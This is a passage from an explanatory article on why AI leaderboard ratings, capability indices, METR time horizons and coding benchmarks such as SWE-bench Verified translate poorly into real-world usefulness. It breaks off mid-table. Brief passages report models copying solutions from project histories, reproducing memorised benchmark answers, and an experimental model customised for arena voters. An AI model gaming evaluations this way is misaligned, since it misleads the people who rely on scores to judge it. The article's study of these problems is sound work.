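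The same gap between two ratings therefore always corresponds to the same odds of winning. But adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating of 1,400 means nothing without the other ratings. A model can also win often without its answers being much better. If voters preferred A nine times out of ten because it opened each answer with a friendlier sentence, A would lead by 382 points.

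The gap also depends on what people ask. Suppose A wins 80% of the time on programming prompts and 45% of the time on everything else. If half the prompts are about programming, A wins 62.5% overall and leads by 89 points. If only a tenth are, A wins 48.5% and trails by 10.

A model's opponents affect its rating because one number per model can't describe every pairing. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C just as often, the formula implies that A beats C 76% of the time. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, no set of ratings fits all three results, and the published gaps will depend on how often each pair was compared.

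Voters' tastes affect the ratings too. LMArena's *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added the length and formatting of answers to the statistical model, to estimate each language model's strength separately from its style. With this adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

### Private tests and a handful of votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that LMArena had let a few developers test many private versions of a model and choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, by chance alone.

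Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Developers can use such data to train models that suit the site's voters.

LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, replying that every developer was welcome to submit models and that a developer who submitted fewer tests than a rival was not being treated unfairly. Fresh votes on the released model would remove the luck from its rating, but not the advantage of having picked the version that voters like best. Llama 4 shows how large that advantage can be. Meta's experimental chat version reached second place in April 2025, but the downloadable version entered the list at 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised for human preference.

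A few votes can also decide first place. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the leader by removing just two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. They found those two by searching for the votes with the most influence on the order, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly means that the top two models were practically tied.

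### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Exam boards use item response theory to compare candidates who sat different exam papers. In this model, a candidate with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). The slope, a, measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. If all the questions have the same slope, this is the Elo curve in different units, with each question treated as an opponent.

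Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores.

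An invented example shows how this compares models that never took the same test. Model X scores 73% on an easy benchmark, and model Z scores 50% on a hard one. Model Y took both, scoring 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, X has a capability of 1 and Y of 2. If the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1, its difficulty must be 3, and Z's capability is also 3, two units ahead of X. But if the hard benchmark has a slope of 2, Z's capability is 2.5, only 1.5 units ahead. Z ranks first with any positive slope, but the size of its lead over X depends on the slope, which can't be determined until more models have taken both tests.

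Data can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, because adding a constant to all the capabilities and difficulties, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every prediction the same. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses another convention and puts GPT-5 at about 150. Even the relative distances between models depend on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness.

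Ho and colleagues write that it isn't clear what a capability of about 2.6 means, and suggest comparing models to familiar ones instead. By that measure, o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. But they add that nobody can easily list the tasks that a model two such jumps ahead of today's could do. They also say that one number can't fully describe a model. Some Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

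To give the scale a more familiar meaning, they fitted a conversion to METR's time horizons, which use human working time:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which agrees with METR's figure, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Across models, the capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose linearly by about 0.55 units a year. This corresponds to a time horizon that grows more than sevenfold each year.

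### Human working time as a unit

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

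METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times. A curve fitted to the results gives the probability of success on a task that takes people time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p, as METR (2026) sets out in a note on its methods:

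horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

An even chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

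*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The original paper had found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

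Hours make the scale easier to understand, but how large an advance looks still depends on whether it is measured in hours or in doublings. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That increase of about seven hours was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it amounted to about one and a quarter doublings.

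### Doublings are not equal steps either

METR's chart uses a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling takes up the same space. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, using an item response model with a flexible curve for how difficulty rises with human time.

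The curve rose fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Estimates based on this curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight-line version of METR's method did. They also put some GPT-4-era models outside METR's original 95% intervals, but the methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

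Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, without any conversion to time, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's straight-line fit may therefore have tracked general ability on the task suite more closely than task length. The exponential trend still holds, but its steps don't all mean the same thing. Nobody yet knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than about 30 hours.

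### How long do the tasks take people?

A unit based on human completion times can't be more reliable than those times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR usually had about four human attempts per task, and used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without usable times.

If people took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

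An error that grew with task length would also affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be understating the growth.

Comparisons with people also depend on how motivated those people were. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses that of humans. Measured against METR's participants, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with humans. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. Even so, this change moved the estimated date at which models reach human level only from early to late 2026.

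METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, because its participants start without any knowledge of the project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. This is sensible, but it means a company can't compare a 27-hour horizon with the hours on its own engineers' timesheets, since those engineers already know the code.

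### Running out of long tasks

Tasks that take people days are expensive to create, and so is timing people on them. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks lay in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity or machine-learning tasks, which developers were training for anyway.

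METR largely agreed about the shortage. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the newest models. It advised against reading anything into a lead of 10 or 20%. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

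Even with the wide interval, people had evidence of how good Opus 4.6 was at long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the suite had 19 tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

New tasks solve part of the problem, and the 27-hour figure comes from such tasks. But they also change what METR is measuring. METR (2026) acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" when it revised its suite in January 2026.

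Cotra wonders whether hours of human work are still a meaningful unit for projects that take weeks. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project often splits into parts that different people can do at the same time. METR already counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model with a horizon of 80 hours might be able to do them if the work is well organised. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a large project is difficult. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring the calendar time that a large team would need.

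### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result, but much ordinary work has neither. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers.

METR doesn't endorse that reading. In explaining the measure, it notes that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work, and that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software work. METR defends the measure on the grounds that horizons seem to grow similarly in other fields, even though their levels differ. Those comparisons are rougher, because METR sometimes had to estimate horizons from overall success rates alone. METR's *How Does Time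 Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that such estimates were within a factor of two on METR's own tasks.

In some fields, human time may be the wrong unit for measuring AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video-understanding tasks and one of a broad range of economically relevant work, in which the time people needed poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. Models can still be better or worse at such work, but a horizon in hours would not describe their ability well.

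Newer evidence partly challenges METR's defence. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on research work inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolated horizons were converted from Epoch's capability scores, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. METR also expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude across kinds of work. A bigger problem for METR is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continued, even METR's growth rate wouldn't apply to this work.

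METR has started to test work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models still did better, with grades rising from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Those grades rank the models and show their rough level, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

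### Why a unit is not yet a mapping

The three scales give different meanings to a step.

| Scale | What fixes the numbers | What a step means |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena rating | The models, voters and prompts; the zero is arbitrary | 100 points more means a 64% expected win rate |
| Epoch's capability scale | A chosen benchmark, WinoGrande | One unit more multiplies the odds of success on WinoGrande by 2.7 |
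| METR time horizon | The time people took on METR's tasks | Twice the horizon means an even chance on tasks that take people twice as long |

Ratings and capability scores are relative, though both can be used to predict further votes or results on further benchmarks. The time horizon is measured in time, which is defined independently of AI, so it can support a claim about a model's absolute level of capability on tasks like METR's, as long as the claim includes the margin of error.

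A software firm couldn't tell from METR's curve alone how many of its repairs a model with a 27-hour horizon could complete. It would also have to know how long each repair would take a newcomer, whether success on its repairs falls with human time as it does on METR's tasks, and how often a repair that passes the automatic checks is good enough to use. It could get these answers by having the model attempt a sample of the firm's repairs, or look to evidence from working developers, which METR has also collected in separate trials.

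## Why benchmark scores do not translate directly into real-world performance

A model that completes 70% of the repairs in a coding benchmark won't necessarily complete 70% of a software firm's repairs. The benchmark may not measure the skill the firm needs, or its repairs may differ from the firm's. A repair that passes the automatic tests may still be unfit to use. The firm's engineers may also get worse results from the model than the evaluators did, or already work so fast that the model saves them no time.

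These problems undermine claims about how well a model will perform, but they undermine a ranking only if they affect some models more than others. Let p be the share of test tasks that a model passes, and q the share of those passes that would be good enough for a firm to use. Ignoring any good work that the test rejects, the firm's success rate is p × q. Suppose model A passes 70% of the tasks and model B passes 60%. If q is 0.5 for both, their real success rates are 35% and 30%, so A still leads. If q is 0.5 for A but 0.65 for B, B leads with 39%. B overtakes A whenever its q is more than 70/60, or about 1.17, times A's.

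### Does the name fit the test?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The researchers used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was meant to measure, what tasks it used and how answers were scored. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps. It uses school word problems and scores answers by whether they exactly match the correct one.

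About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different researchers. Only 53% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only what authors reported, and a benchmark may measure the right thing even if nobody has published evidence that it does.

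One way to get such evidence is to compare a test's results with those of other tests. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks. A test has convergent validity if its results agree closely with those of other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they agree less closely with those of tests of different constructs. For example, marks in the history exam written in difficult prose should agree closely with marks in other history exams and less closely with reading marks. If they agree more closely with reading marks, the exam fails the second check.

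Campbell and Fiske also wanted to know how much of the agreement between tests comes from the testing method. Two multiple-choice tests may rank pupils similarly because some pupils are good at eliminating wrong answers, whatever the subject.

### Comparing benchmarks that share a label

Desai and colleagues adapted these checks to their results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Few AI benchmarks have been through such checks, so the researchers had no established test to compare a new one with. Instead, they labeled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and compared whole groups. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or whose rankings were sensitive to answer formatting. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two benchmarks' model rankings. This correlation runs from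 −1 to 1, like Kendall's tau, but gives extra weight to large changes of rank.

Capability benchmarks with the same label tended to rank models similarly, but their rankings were often just as similar to those from benchmarks with other labels. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks, for example, agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Only summarisation benchmarks produced distinct rankings. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two such benchmarks was often close to zero or negative, so a model's rank on one gave little indication of its rank on the other.

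The scoring method mattered too. When the researchers predicted how well two benchmarks would agree, a shared answer format had about twice the weight of a shared concept. In one comparison, bias benchmarks agreed better when they came from the same test but covered different groups than when they covered the same group but came from different tests. For example, BBQ's rankings for gender were closer to its rankings for race than to another test's rankings for gender.

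An example from the bias benchmark BBQ suggests why its accuracy score correlates so closely with scores on reasoning tests. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, but it may also just be bad at noticing when information is missing. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

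The results supported some benchmark labels. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmless requests. Their developers created them because refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down almost anything. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, and vice versa, as one would expect if the tests measure what their names suggest.

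Scores on reasoning and knowledge tests can correlate even if the tests are good. Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the leading theory of human cognitive abilities also predicts that these abilities correlate, and explains this with a general factor. Desai and colleagues didn't control for such a factor, which is probably strong among models that range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Good tests can also correlate weakly. Doctors assess newborns by adding up five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. "Bias" may similarly be a collection of separate problems. Freiesleben recommends writing down in advance how an ability should relate to others, so that the results can provide evidence against the test.

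A buyer who uses a knowledge benchmark to find the model that reasons best will rank the models in roughly the right order, even though the score is a poor measure of how well a model reasons. A benchmark's label can matter much more for safety, because different models may rank first on two safety tests with the same name.

### Tasks that are easy to find and mark

Even an accurately named test can consist of unusual examples. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, while about 41% included some tasks invented for the benchmark. About 39% included some items chosen because they were readily available. Exams are a common source of such items. Contestants in AIME, an American mathematics contest, can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on AIME could still make mistakes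 with the larger numbers in an engineer's calculations.

Problems with large numbers could change the AIME ranking, because they would not lower every model's success rate by the same amount. If a model can run a calculator program, its success rate would barely fall, and it might overtake a model that does better on AIME's own questions.

The need to score answers further limits which tasks benchmarks include. About 81% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match, which works only if a question has one right answer that the evaluator can write down beforehand. For software benchmarks, evaluators look for fixes that come with automated tests. Developers tend to write such tests for clearly specified work, so these benchmarks may leave out the vague requests that take up much of a programmer's day.

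Developers also train models on tasks that a program can grade, because they can then reward each success automatically. Models may therefore be better at the kind of work in benchmarks than at other work of the same length. This training raises all their scores, but it raises them most for the models that had the most of it, just as unequal practice does for multiple-choice tests. Benchmarks built from paid work avoid part of the problem, though someone still has to judge the results.

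### When working code is not good enough

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported problem from an open-source software project and asks for a patch, a change to the code. The model scores a point if the patch passes the project's tests. To be accepted into the project, the patch would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents and say whether they would accept them. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

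Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model would get an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

Even with this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Without it, the difference was 35 points. The adjusted difference was 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and 43 points for pytest, a testing tool, so a firm can't estimate the maintainers' score by subtracting a fixed number from the automatic one. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but ignored the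 project's standards.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in both the automatic tests and the maintainers' review, but GPT-5 fell from second place in the tests to a tie for last in the review. Of the ten pairs of models, six kept their order, three swapped and one became a tie. The automatic tests hardly separated the top three models, which passed 63, 61 and 60 tasks, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code noticeably lower in quality than that of the newer Claude models. Automatic scoring therefore raised some models' scores more than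 others.

The exact horizons are uncertain, as METR warns. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short and of similar length, so the estimates rely on extrapolation. The evidence that automatic scores are too high is strong, but five models and 95 tasks are too few to establish how often the models' ranking changes. METR also found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the automatic ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it left out GPT-5, the only model in the sample that had not led the field when it was released.

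A patch that is not ready to use can still save programmers time. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of work on average. The original programmers had taken about 1.3 hours per task, so the agent might have saved a good deal of time if reading and correcting its code was as quick as the reviewers thought. This is only a possibility, because it is based on four patches and rough estimates.

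### How SWE-bench Verified lost its place

The automatic tests also had faults. Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, using problems that people had already solved in 12 Python projects. Some of its tasks were impossible to solve from the description. OpenAI therefore had programmers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this smaller set as a more reliable test, and companies soon made it a standard part of their model announcements.

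OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

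The most common fault was tests that accepted only one solution. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the problem but gave the function another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. If a model could not pass any of those 82 tasks legitimately, its highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time.

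GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that later versions of the software included it. The projects' code is public, and AI developers train models on such code. When OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark, each reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, sometimes word for word.

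Together, these two problems can change a ranking. If no model was trained on the solutions, every model fails an impossible task and the order stays the same. But a model that reproduces the required function name from its training data passes where an equally skilled model fails. OpenAI showed that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but not that the amounts were equal.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of those must have been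 broken. Some were probably too easy because their tests accepted incomplete work. The model may have seen others in training.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Copying gives an advantage only to the models that do it.

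Outsiders can't easily correct either ranking. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could rescore the models on the sound tasks and see whether the order changes. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish such audits and give a second score for the cleaner part of a benchmark.

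### When people use the model

A model usually answers a benchmark question directly, with all the relevant facts in front of it. Members of the public have to decide which facts to give it and what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters in medicine. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

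The researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Each participant had to say what condition might be responsible and what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever other source they liked. They also gave the situations directly to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
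|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than people without one. The models evidently contained most of the knowledge needed to name the condition, but that knowledge seldom appeared in the participants' final answers.

A look at 30 of the conversations suggests that both sides were responsible. Participants often left out important symptoms or described them wrongly, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. To succeed, a person has to describe the problem well, the model has to respond correctly, and the person has to recognise the right suggestion. If each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work only 34% of the time. (The 70% is invented, since the study doesn't divide the failures this way.)

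Badly described symptoms make the task harder for any model, so part of this loss should not affect the ranking. But a model that asks about missing symptoms will learn about more of them than one that answers immediately, and a medical exam with complete questions gives no credit for asking. The study tested only three models, too few to show how often the ranking would change. It does show that a model can know much more than the average person without helping that person at all.

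The participants were also reading about an illness they did not have. The three models are several generations old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but developers would have to test this with people. Bean and colleagues found that conversations with simulated patients also failed to predict how real users would do. Researchers check for the same gap in misuse risk by running trials with novices in biology laboratories.

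### Experienced developers in their own projects

Programmers are more expert users, but they may also have less to gain from AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers working on mature projects they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

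The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help. But those percentages don't measure how long a person would have needed, or how long it takes to check and correct the model's work. A developer who knows the code well can often fix a problem quickly, and a mature project has high standards for documentation and style. The tools could therefore slow such developers down even if the benchmark scores were accurate.

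The result applies to early 2025, and METR no longer treats it as describing current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial and participants | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
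| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI had probably begun to speed developers up by early 2026, but considers the new figures a poor guide to the size of the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to join the study for that reason. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

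A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer submitted only the first eight tasks, the trial would find a saving of 10%.

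The trial had other problems too. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but would also be less like their ordinary work.

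A survey avoids these problems but relies on people's own estimates. METR (2026) reported in May that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Value differs from speed because someone may use AI to finish a lot of extra work that was hardly worth doing. The first trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates, and METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR's early check of what some respondents had published also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

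Both trials compared working with AI to working without it, so neither tested whether a benchmark ranks models correctly for this kind of work. Developers who know the code well have less to gain from any model, so familiarity should not change the ranking. A project's high standards could change it, because they add more time when a model writes untidy code. Researchers would have to assign different models to developers at random to find out whether the best model on a benchmark also saves the most time.

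### Scores can also be too low

Evaluators can also underestimate a model if the test contains faulty items or if they don't elicit its best performance, so a cautious reader can't simply mark every score down.

SWE-bench Verified probably overstates real-world performance even after accounting for tests that wrongly reject good patches. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would accept half of those patches, or 30. For 60 to be the right score, 30 of the 40 failures would have to be good patches that the tests wrongly rejected. METR checked a small number of rejected patches, covering 27 problems, and found a good patch for only one problem. At that rate, only one or two of the 40 failures would be good patches.

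METR didn't choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests a higher rate. But even if every faulty task OpenAI found, about 16 in every 100, had rejected a patch that maintainers would accept, the total would rise only to 46. The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so other tasks may also be faulty, but there would have to be many more of them for the total to reach 60.

Weak elicitation could make a bigger difference. The agents in METR's comparison had one attempt and received no comments, while a human contributor usually gets a review and a chance to revise. METR says that better prompts or feedback might fix many of the problems the maintainers found, and that the results don't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. If a reviewer's comments made half of the 30 rejected patches in the example acceptable, the number of usable patches would rise from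 30 to 45, though the firm would have to count the reviewer's time as a cost.

Repeated attempts can help too, if the user can tell when one has worked. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model often fails the same task every time, so the gain would usually be smaller.

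Scaffolds suit some models better than others. If an evaluator tests every model with the same basic scaffold, a model may rank below a rival that it would beat when used in its developer's product.

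## Methods for tying a score to a real-world result

Benchmark scores can be too high or too low, so to make a level claim, an evaluator has to measure how scores relate to the real-world result.

### Building a mapping

Suppose a software firm wants to predict how much of a model's work its engineers would accept. It first has to choose a criterion it can count, such as repairs accepted after at most one round of comments, because "useful code" is too vague. Next, it has several models attempt a sample of real repairs and records the share accepted for each. It fits a line or curve that predicts this share from the benchmark score, and calculates how far off the predictions usually are. Then it tests the line or curve on models that weren't used to fit it, writing down each prediction before measuring the result. The firm has to check the fit again when new models arrive or when it starts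 using models for other work.

Here are invented results for eight models.

| Benchmark score | Share of work accepted (%) | Prediction from the line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10 |
| 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 40 | 27 | 30 |
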